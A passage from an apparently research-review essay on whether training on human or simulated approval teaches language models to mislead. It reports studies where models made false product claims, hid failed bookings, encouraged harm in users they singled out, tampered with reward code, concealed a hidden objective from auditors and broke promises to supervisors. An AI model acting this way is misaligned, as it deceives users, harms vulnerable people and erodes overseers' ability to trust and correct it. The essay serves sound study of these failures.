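The LessWrong version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who describe their work as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They say the flawed rewards were part of the design and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the models to deceive. On truncation, they answer that it is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input to simulate real judges, who don't have time to check a long source for every answer.

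The reply's point about intention is fair, because many ordinary rewards are hackable and using one isn't the same as asking for deception. The reply is weaker on how closely the researchers' setup resembled ordinary RLHF, which matters more than their intentions for understanding what RLHF does in practice. Some truncation may be common, but most developers would want to fix it if it made about seven questions in eight unanswerable.

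The readers in the study had only three minutes, but they had the story and could look up a suspicious quotation. The reward was computed without the story, which made it easier to fool than the people it was supposed to imitate. Chandna and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments the design drew on gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

Some real feedback comes from people who don't consult the source. A manager who asks for a summary of a long report to avoid reading it will rate the summary without knowing what it left out. The reading experiment is relevant to that kind of feedback, which the theory of partial observability also covers, but it is much less informative about training in which the judges have the evidence and the time to use it.

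### Which claims survive

The faults in the training code don't change how people judged the outputs. Readers who had the passage approved 65 to 70% of the wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41 to 47%, and the critique doesn't challenge that measurement. If anything, the critique makes the increase more surprising, because RLHF trained the policy on a reward computed without the passage, yet the policy's arguments became more persuasive to people who had it.

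The reading task does not support the claim that a standard pipeline produced this effect, and the size of the effect there is little evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is more reliable, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward depended on running the code. But that reward was a rule based on two easy tests and involved no model of human approval. The result shows that optimising against a hurried reviewer's habits can produce programs that get past hurried reviewers, which is a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

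The repaired run doesn't show that the problem has gone, either, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch. To combine figures from the two studies, suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72% while the share of wrong answers that people approve rises from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of all answers that are wrong but approved would fall from about 24% to 20%. Users would be better off overall, but a reviewer would catch only 30% of the remaining errors, down from 53%. Whether this counts as a success depends on how much a developer relies on people to catch errors.

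Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They accept that this has happened in deployed products, but say those cases involved user feedback, whereas standard RLHF relies on annotator feedback. The difference matters because annotators follow instructions, and a developer can test them on questions with known answers and drop the careless ones, as Wen and colleagues did. Users have no instructions to follow, have a stake in the answer and may simply like good news.

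The original experiment falls partly on each side of this line. Its task-specific reward model learned from recruited judges, but it also used votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public rate answers to their own questions. Those voters rated other models' answers and gave the policy no feedback as it trained, so it couldn't adapt to them individually. The GPT-4o update, whose reward included users' thumbs-up ratings, is therefore weak evidence about annotators, and judgments by paid readers on set questions are weak evidence about users.

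### A simulated shop

A separate experiment avoids the objection that the model had no way of knowing the answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. In the main test, an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant has information about each product's features. Across 3,600 scenarios, the researchers varied whether this information listed the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. They counted how often the assistant claimed that this product had the feature. These are the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

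| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the bottom row, the assistant had the correct information in its prompt but contradicted it about two-thirds of the time. After RLHF, the older Llama 2 behaved similarly, with 79.1% and 70.9% in the lower two rows.

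Liang and colleagues say that RLHF amplified false claims "substantially more" when the truth was unknown, but that depends on how the increase is measured. The odds of a false claim grew more when the feature was unspecified (about 21-fold) than when it was absent (about 16-fold), but the rate of false claims grew more when the feature was absent (nearly sixfold, compared with about fourfold).

The researchers also asked whether the model had lost track of the truth or had stopped reporting it. They put the question about the feature to the model in multiple-choice form and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is

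BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the claims the model makes to customers. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly (or invert them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would) and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model did not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it". Multiple-choice probabilities are a rough measure of what a model represents, but the counts of false claims don't depend on them.

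The trained model also paltered more, using true statements to give a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. To estimate the harm, the researchers scored each purchase as −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, while the loss associated with unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. A judge who looks only for false statements would miss paltering, the more damaging behavior after training.

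The figures for paltering are less reliable than those for false claims. People asked to label such rhetoric barely agreed, with agreement scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study used a language model for the labels, which matched the human majority in 70 to 90% of cases. The effects were also much smaller outside the shop. On a benchmark covering 100 other assistant roles, paltering rose by 7.9%, compared with 57.8% in the shop.

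A more basic limitation is that a language model, rather than people, supplied the feedback for this training. The models came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by the same group, in which Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the customer, chose a product and picked which of two conversations was preferable. It did so without learning whether the product had the feature. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell. For Llama 2 the value fell below zero, so the customers would have done better to buy nothing. This strongly supports the theory of partial observability in a setting built to match it, but people might be more suspicious of a shop assistant than the simulated customer was.

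In both the shop and the original reading experiment, whatever supplied the reward had no access to the facts. Accuracy rose by 23 points in the repaired reading task, the only run where the reward model had the full story. The judge's access to evidence is therefore the most plausible explanation for the different outcomes, although the run with truncation restored shows that it can't be the only factor.

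### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would take one capable model, give it complete inputs, and train separate versions on comparisons from two groups of real annotators. One group would have the sources and enough time to consult them, and the other would see only the answers. Each group's reward model would receive exactly what that group saw. Another version, trained on the answer key, would serve as the control. New evaluators would then judge answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, without knowing which version wrote each answer.

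The broad claim of Wen and colleagues would stand if people approved more wrong answers even from the version whose annotators had the sources, but not from the control. A rise only in the version whose annotators lacked the sources would point to missing evidence as the cause. If neither version showed a rise, the original result probably depended on its particular model and prompts. Repeating the comparison with ratings from people who use the answers to make their own decisions would show whether user feedback has a different effect.

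People could judge the outputs of the models that Chandna and colleagues have already trained with and without the full story. Nobody has done this yet, and it would help while taking much less work. The original human study took 150 hours, and a similar one on these outputs would need no new training.

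## What happens when a system can influence the people whose feedback trains it?

Training on user feedback gives a model opportunities to influence its raters that training on annotator feedback mostly doesn't. Annotators are usually strangers who judge a finished answer, while users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation and may act on what they read. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on simulated user ratings. The models learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage gambling, drug use and theft. When only a few users rewarded such encouragement, a model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

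### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started their main experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already been through safety training. They put it into four kinds of conversation, each one or two turns long.

| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft, and hopes for encouragement | To encourage it |
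| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To hide the failure |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They used these labels to update the model that wrote the replies, using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). The updated model held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until user satisfaction stopped rising. A company could do the same with real people by releasing a model, collecting ratings and retraining it.

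KTO can only reinforce variations that appear in the model's replies, and at the start nearly all of those replies were harmless. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her she was "just borrowing against your future winnings". Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama.

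In the booking conversations, users tended to give low ratings to replies that mentioned the error. The model found three ways to avoid mentioning it: saying that the booking had gone through, carrying on as though it had never tried to book, and discouraging the user from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

A false confirmation is what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because the user overestimates what the assistant achieved. When the assistant instead discourages the user, the user knows that nobody has booked a flight but no longer wants one, so the same result earns a better rating. Of the three quantities introduced at the start, the assistant has changed the standard behind the person's approval, not the outcome.

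### Finding the few users who reward harm

Most people in a therapy-like conversation probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into "gameable" ones, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while behaving appropriately with the rest.

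Training can reward harmful behavior even when it works on only a small minority of users. Suppose, for example, that harmful encouragement earns three points more than honest advice from a gameable user and three points less from anyone else. If 2% of users are gameable and the model can't identify them, encouragement earns an average of 2.88 points less than honest advice. Now suppose that 90% of gameable users have some visible trait that only 1% of other users share. A user with that trait has about a 65% chance of being gameable, so encouraging users who have it earns an average of about 0.9 points more than honest advice. The model then gets the most reward by encouraging those users and giving everyone else honest advice.

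The scarcity of ratings may help too. If every conversation with a gameable user ranked at the top, that 2% could supply nearly a third of the conversations marked with a thumbs-up. Users moderately satisfied with honest advice would not appear in the training data.

In the first version of this experiment, the model received notes about each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Because these notes could have given away whom to target, the researchers ran another version in which the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, with gameable users preferring red and the others blue. The model learned to target the users who preferred red even faster. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful.

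In another version, gameable and other users started with identical notes and messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Half the users in these follow-up tests were gameable, so the tests show which cues a model can use, but not whether it could use the weakest ones to find gameable users when they make up only 2% of all users.

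Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect with ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores often barely changed, even when every user in training had been gameable. With 2% gameable users, the therapy model scored no differently from the original model. A benchmark that doesn't contain the cue can't trigger the behaviour. The researchers recommend inspecting outputs on the conversations used in training, which only the developer can do.

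### Why the remedies sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the model safe while it learned from users by mixing standard safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was in those conversations. A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of data didn't conflict, since the model could refuse the typical harmful requests in the safety data and still encourage users whose profiles suggested they would reward it for doing so.

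The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini to find and remove harmful conversations before training. They tested a general instruction to look for harm, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

The judge recognised most of the flagrant cases in the therapy and political conversations, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases that passed. If users prefer encouraging replies, each round of training favours the most encouraging ones that the judge will accept.

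In the booking and advice conversations, the judge missed the harm. Its input included the booking tool's error, and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception. Filtering stopped the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge often missed. Training optimises the policy against such a filter too, so the filter's mistakes matter as much as a reward model's. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini would probably catch more of the subtle cases, but replies it only just accepts could still teach the model to go further.

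Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When Williams and colleagues prompted a therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had to use a forceful prompt to get detailed reasons, and they caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

### What simulated users can show

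The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and so decided what those users would reward. In some conversations, the instructions led them to reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues themselves call the advice setting unrealistic, because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience and could then rate later replies more highly. The booking tool also failed every time, which no real tool does. We therefore can't use the experiments to estimate how often such behaviour would arise in a real product.

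Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how common it is. Their 2% result means only a small minority of real users would have to give feedback like this for the behaviour to emerge. They give several reasons to expect some do: people enjoy validation, they rate advice before its consequences arrive, they can't see everything a system did, and a few may deliberately reward harm. Testing this on real users would be expensive and would expose vulnerable people to harmful advice.

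They also cite Wen and colleagues as evidence that real people can be misled in this way. That study is weaker evidence than it looked in 2024, because its model was trained for the reading task on stories with most of the text missing. The people in the study did approve more wrong answers, but they were recruited judges, and the model had no information about them as individuals, so it could exploit only weaknesses that many judges share.

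I find the booking result the easiest to believe, because a user doesn't have to be gullible to rate "your flight is booked" above an error message. But a real traveller would eventually discover there was no ticket, and might complain or stop using the assistant. The simulated conversations ended before that could happen. The therapy result depends more on the simulation, because it requires a minority of users whose ratings differ sharply from everyone else's and whose messages reveal the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows that companies do train on thumbs-up ratings, but nobody has tested whether that model singled out particular users.

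### From exploiting people to changing them

Williams and colleagues call their finding feedback gaming, because the model took advantage of the simulated therapy users' existing desire for encouragement. They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to someone's values. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, defines feedback tampering more broadly as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. By that definition, talking someone out of a flight to get a better rating is a mild case.

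Current systems can change what people think. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. After the debaters had practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have said, the AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

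The AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when it had to write at their pace, sending a message of about 50 words every 90 seconds. Without that limit, its messages had averaged nearly 300 words and arrived with almost no delay, so its advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can supply. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

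These results measure how well the systems could persuade when researchers instructed them to. They don't show that training on approval makes a model persuasive or inclined to persuade. But they do mean that a lack of ability is no longer much protection against a model that is rewarded for influencing its users.

### Designs that remove the incentive

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked how to build agents that gain nothing by tampering, however capable they become. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper if it can tamper and doing so would raise the reward it receives. To check a design, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. If no path runs from the agent's actions through the feedback process to its reward, the agent has no such goal, but if there is a path, it may have one.

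Everitt and colleagues use the example of a small grid world to compare what different agents would do. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks instead. A user standing on one square will correct the reward function if the agent passes, but the agent can also walk around the user, or step on other squares that change the reward directly.

| How the agent plans | What it does |
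|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds valuable, then collects both |
| Judges the future by its current reward function and anticipates changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges the future by its current reward function and ignores possible changes to it | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wants | Goes to the user, then collects diamonds |
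| Predicts what the user would have wanted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function has no reason to make that function more generous, because the change wouldn't raise its score under the current one. But if it expects the function to be corrected, it has a reason to prevent the correction. An agent rewarded for collecting rocks, for example, would collect fewer of them if a correction made it stop. If the agent instead plans as though its current reward function will govern all its future actions, it neither seeks correction nor resists it.

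This guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, but a person's opinions affect the world in other ways too. Someone who comes to trust a chatbot completely will rate it differently, and will also spend, vote and follow advice differently. If any of those other changes raises the chatbot's reward, it may still have an incentive to influence the person, even though it gains nothing from better ratings.

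Misleading the reward function about what happened is a separate problem, and Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs. The booking assistant has seen the error message, so if the developer could compute its reward from what it knows instead of what the user sees, a false confirmation would earn nothing. This requires a reliable way to read the agent's beliefs, which the paper doesn't provide.

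### Learning a fact or choosing an answer

The agent that treats corrections as evidence belongs to a class that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define mathematically. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent is only finding out a fact about its environment that its actions can't alter. In symbols, there must be a fixed rule P(R | μ), giving the probability that reward function R is the right one in environment μ, such that

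P(R | h) = sum over all environments μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here h is the history of everything the agent has done and observed. It can change the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, but it can't change which reward function is right in that environment.

In one example, a child will pursue whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 if banking is the goal, and medicine is worth 1 if medicine is the goal. The child can ask only one parent, and the type of learning depends on what the parents would say.

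| What the parents would say | What choosing a parent does | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | May change the answer, but not its probability | Influenceable but not riggable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this | Determines the answer | Riggable |

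In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets 10. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever career becomes the goal. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Asking the father would have been better by the standards of both a banker and a doctor, but the child accepts this sure loss to end up with the easier goal.

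A riggable learner can also avoid learning. In one grid-world experiment, both parents would say "doctor" if asked which career was right, and each step subtracted 0.1 from the score. An agent that hadn't asked either parent treated each career as half right, so it went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. By the standard either parent would have given, it scored −0.1. An assistant trained on its users' stated wishes could similarly do better by not asking a question that might make its task harder.

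Preventing the agent from changing the odds isn't always enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it will want the other side to win. It's still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

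Treating a user's answer as evidence of what they want removes the incentive to manipulate it, because an agent can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a direction it chooses. Suppose a chatbot thinks there is a 50% chance that a user wants to stop smoking. If it asks plainly, people who want to stop say yes 90% of the time, and people who don't say yes 10% of the time. A yes raises its estimate to 90% and a no lowers it to 10%. The two answers are equally likely, so the average is still 50%. If the chatbot instead asks a leading question to which everyone says no, its estimate stays at 50% whatever the user wants, and it loses the information a plain question would have given it.

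By contrast, a chatbot that accepts the user's answer as settling the matter has an incentive to ask the leading question if a user who doesn't want to stop is easier to please. It has the same incentive if it can predict the effect of a leading question but interprets the answer as if the question had been neutral. Ordinary training on thumbs-up ratings is closer to this case. The policy learns what produces a thumbs-up, and the training doesn't discount ratings obtained by manipulation. Discounting them would resemble the correction for judges' beliefs that Lang and colleagues proposed, and would require an equally accurate model of how people respond.

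Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to specify how feedback relates to what people want. Designers usually assume that people choose more or less rationally, but this doesn't describe feedback from someone the agent has manipulated. An agent with a mistaken model of this relationship may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Because it still values information, it might forcefully interrogate a user to get it.

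Armstrong and colleagues offer a counterfactual alternative. If an agent is told to follow whatever instructions appear in an envelope an hour from now, it can write them itself. If it is instead told to follow the instructions that would have appeared had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. This avoids having to specify how manipulated feedback relates to people's wishes, but the agent must be able to predict what people would have said without its influence. It may also ignore a sensible correction that people would not have made if it had stayed off.

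Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. But the earlier Pong example suggests that people should keep giving feedback, because the agent exploited its reward model after they stopped. Continued feedback corrects the reward model's mistakes but also gives the policy more chances to influence the people who provide it. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns from evidence but plans as though nobody will ever change the learning process, so it has no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it goes wrong.

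### When people's preferences really change

Uninfluenceable learning works best when there is a stable fact about what someone wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers cases where there is no such fact. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. If the assistant is maximising her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may be easier than continuing to encourage better habits. Alice ends up eating badly and sincerely content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

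Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a changing mental state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person can value the same action differently in each state, and the system's actions can move them from one state to another. If no policy is best according to every state the person could reach, the mathematics alone doesn't determine what the system should do.

In another example, a recommendation system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates conspiracy content at first, so he rates the first item −100. Once it has changed him, he rates each further item +100. If the system adds up his ratings as they arrive, its total is zero after two items and positive after three. Over three or more items, its best policy is therefore to convert Bob and keep him converted.

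Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, provided the developer recorded them before anything had influenced him. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Retraining on new feedback might not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same.

A system that acts on a person's initial preferences can harm them even when those preferences are sound. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

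Limiting how far ahead a system plans rules out influence that takes many steps. It can also remove the incentive for influence that lowers the system's reward at first. But clickbait gets an immediate response, so even a system that plans one step ahead will use it. A system that plans further ahead can learn that clickbait eventually drives users away. The best planning horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence, and no single choice removes all of it. A later section covers a related idea, having people approve each step in advance.

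Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could follow and find a serious cost in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to being influenced |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
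| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they change | Often allows the system to do nothing useful |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Allows quick influence such as clickbait, and limits ability |
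| Privileged reward | The version of the person that the designer considers right | Requires a moral choice, and can still push people away from that version |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version of the person that could exist | Often allows the system to do nothing useful |

Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for chatbots to the final-reward objective, because the annotator judges a reply after reading it. Training uses that judgement even if the reply flattered or misled the annotator. The last objective in the table, which they proposed, permits a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system. For Bob, this permits only inaction, because his two selves disagree about every other policy.

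The comparison leaves open whether a better objective exists, because it covers only eight candidates in small examples whose numbers the researchers chose. They acknowledge that the conflict between Bob's two selves depends on those numbers. They also point out that a different story with the same mathematics can reverse our intuitions. Bob's numbers could equally describe a reluctant pupil whom a tutor teaches to enjoy algebra, and most people would want the tutor to succeed. Any formula based only on the ratings would treat the two cases the same, so somebody has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

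Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without having settled these questions. Many of the failures in this section don't raise those questions. A user whose booking has failed needs to know about the error, and it's hard to imagine that user later being glad the assistant had lied.

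## Does a model trained on gameable approval come to pursue approval itself?

A model that games approval may have learned particular habits that happened to score well, or it may have learned to predict what its grader will reward and produce that. The grader is the person, reward model or automatic test that scores the model's outputs. Recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend more on what it predicts the grader will reward, even when its developers want something else. Most of this evidence comes from coding tasks with automatic graders, so it is only indirect evidence about training with human approval.

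### Two ways to earn the same score

As far as anyone knows, the summarisation model that learned to copy whole sentences had only a habit of copying and wasn't trying to please its labellers. A model that was trying to please them would have written the same summaries as long as they rewarded copying. If they had started to penalise it, that model would have stopped copying as soon as it learned of the change, while a model with only the habit would have continued until further training weakened the habit.

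*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can be reward-seeking on coding tasks but not in conversation. It also doesn't have to value approval for its own sake; it might seek approval to stop its developers from modifying it.

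The difference between having a habit of gaming approval and pursuing approval itself matters most in new situations. A habit carries over only to situations that resemble training, but a reward-seeking model can exploit an unfamiliar flaw as soon as it detects one. Further training can weaken a habit, but a reward-seeking model may only learn that this particular grader checks for this particular trick. Safety tests are also less informative for a reward-seeking model, because it will behave honestly during any test that it expects to reward honesty.

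Observing a model game its task usually doesn't settle which explanation is right. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the research and advocacy group MIRI, reproduces results from the evaluation organisation METR in which a model hacked one task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt asked the model not to cheat, and 95% when it asked the model to use only methods the designer likely intended. The model clearly wasn't doing what the prompt asked, but a persistent habit would explain that just as well as pursuit of a high score. Similarly, the chat models that targeted vulnerable users may have learned only which cues went with high ratings.

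### Why reward need not become the goal

The best-known argument against expecting models to seek reward is Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). It argues that policy-gradient methods such as PPO strengthen whatever computations led to the reward, rather than giving the policy a goal to pursue.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later discover that the button causes the reward, but it has no history of acting on that fact. If the robot pressed the button, it would be trained to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish, so a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone.

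Turner disputes the common argument that training selects policies for high reward and so must eventually produce policies that pursue it. Selection, Turner argues, favours everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but people don't generally try to maximise it.

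This limits what we can conclude from the agents that Everitt and colleagues studied. Some of those agents tampered with their reward functions, but the researchers had built them all to plan for reward. Turner asks whether training would ever produce such a planner.

Turner has since acknowledged that the argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning and graders before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it can generate the thought "the grader probably checks this" in an early attempt. If that attempt scores well, training will strengthen the thought along with everything else in the attempt. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

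His standard is stricter than the one Højmark and colleagues use. He defines a reward optimiser as a model that reliably chooses getting reward over completing the task when it can't do both. A model could be strongly reward-seeking, in the sense that its beliefs about the grader shape its behaviour, without meeting his standard.

### Exploiting flaws that training had not rewarded

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether small forms of gaming lead to larger ones. The researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. The model sometimes changed the code, which no earlier task had rewarded, but in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

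Turner takes this result as support for his view, since a model that mainly pursued reward would have changed the code much more often. Still, flattery and minor cheating did occasionally generalise to altering the reward. The rate is weak evidence about ordinary training because the researchers had arranged the tasks to lead towards tampering. The model was also far less capable than current ones.

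Marks and colleagues obtained a much stronger effect in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by first teaching a model about the biases of reward models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They began by training it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as favoring film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places.

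They then generated several answers to each prompt and scored each answer by how many of the relevant biases it exploited. They removed every example that involved any of five chosen biases, then used DPO to train the model to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. The trained model exploited those five biases more often too.

Separate habits can't easily explain that increase, because the preference training never rewarded the five biases. The documents linked them to the other biases by describing them all as things reward models like. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a feature that was active both when the model exploited various biases and when it processed the documents about them. This is tentative evidence of a shared mechanism, although in the original model the same feature responded to chemistry and other technical text.

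The experiment shows that a model can learn a general policy of seeking high scores from reward models if it has information about what raises those scores. It doesn't show that RLHF normally produces such a policy, because the researchers supplied the list of biases and prompted the model to exploit them when generating its training data. They then trained the model to hide its objective, and it almost never revealed that objective to an automated interrogator. Asking a model whether it is pursuing approval is therefore not a reliable test.

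### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues test for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. They train two copies of the model on thousands of synthetic memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents might describe an OpenAI code grader that prefers double quotation marks and users who prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do coding tasks whose prompts mention neither preference.

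If R₁ is how often the model uses double quotation marks when it believes that the grader prefers them and users don't, and R₂ is how often it uses them when it believes the reverse, then

grader gap = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure from flattening out when a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

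The method has to set the grader against another party, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it and adopt the style to please them. In early trials with one party at a time, the method couldn't distinguish models that the researchers had trained to please different parties. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and choose what it thinks the evaluator wants. The documents never described how AI models behave, since a model might simply imitate the behaviour described.

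To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its preference poorly, and the unmodified model already favoured the grader. A gap measured at a single point may therefore be biased, and changes in the gap over training are better evidence.

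They looked for such changes at four points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used three neutral features of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law that served as a control. The gap between any two of the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, all the gaps should have widened. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

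The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its coding task. The researchers used the models from the log-falsification test described earlier, which believed that the grader and OpenAI's leaders wanted opposite things. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
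|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

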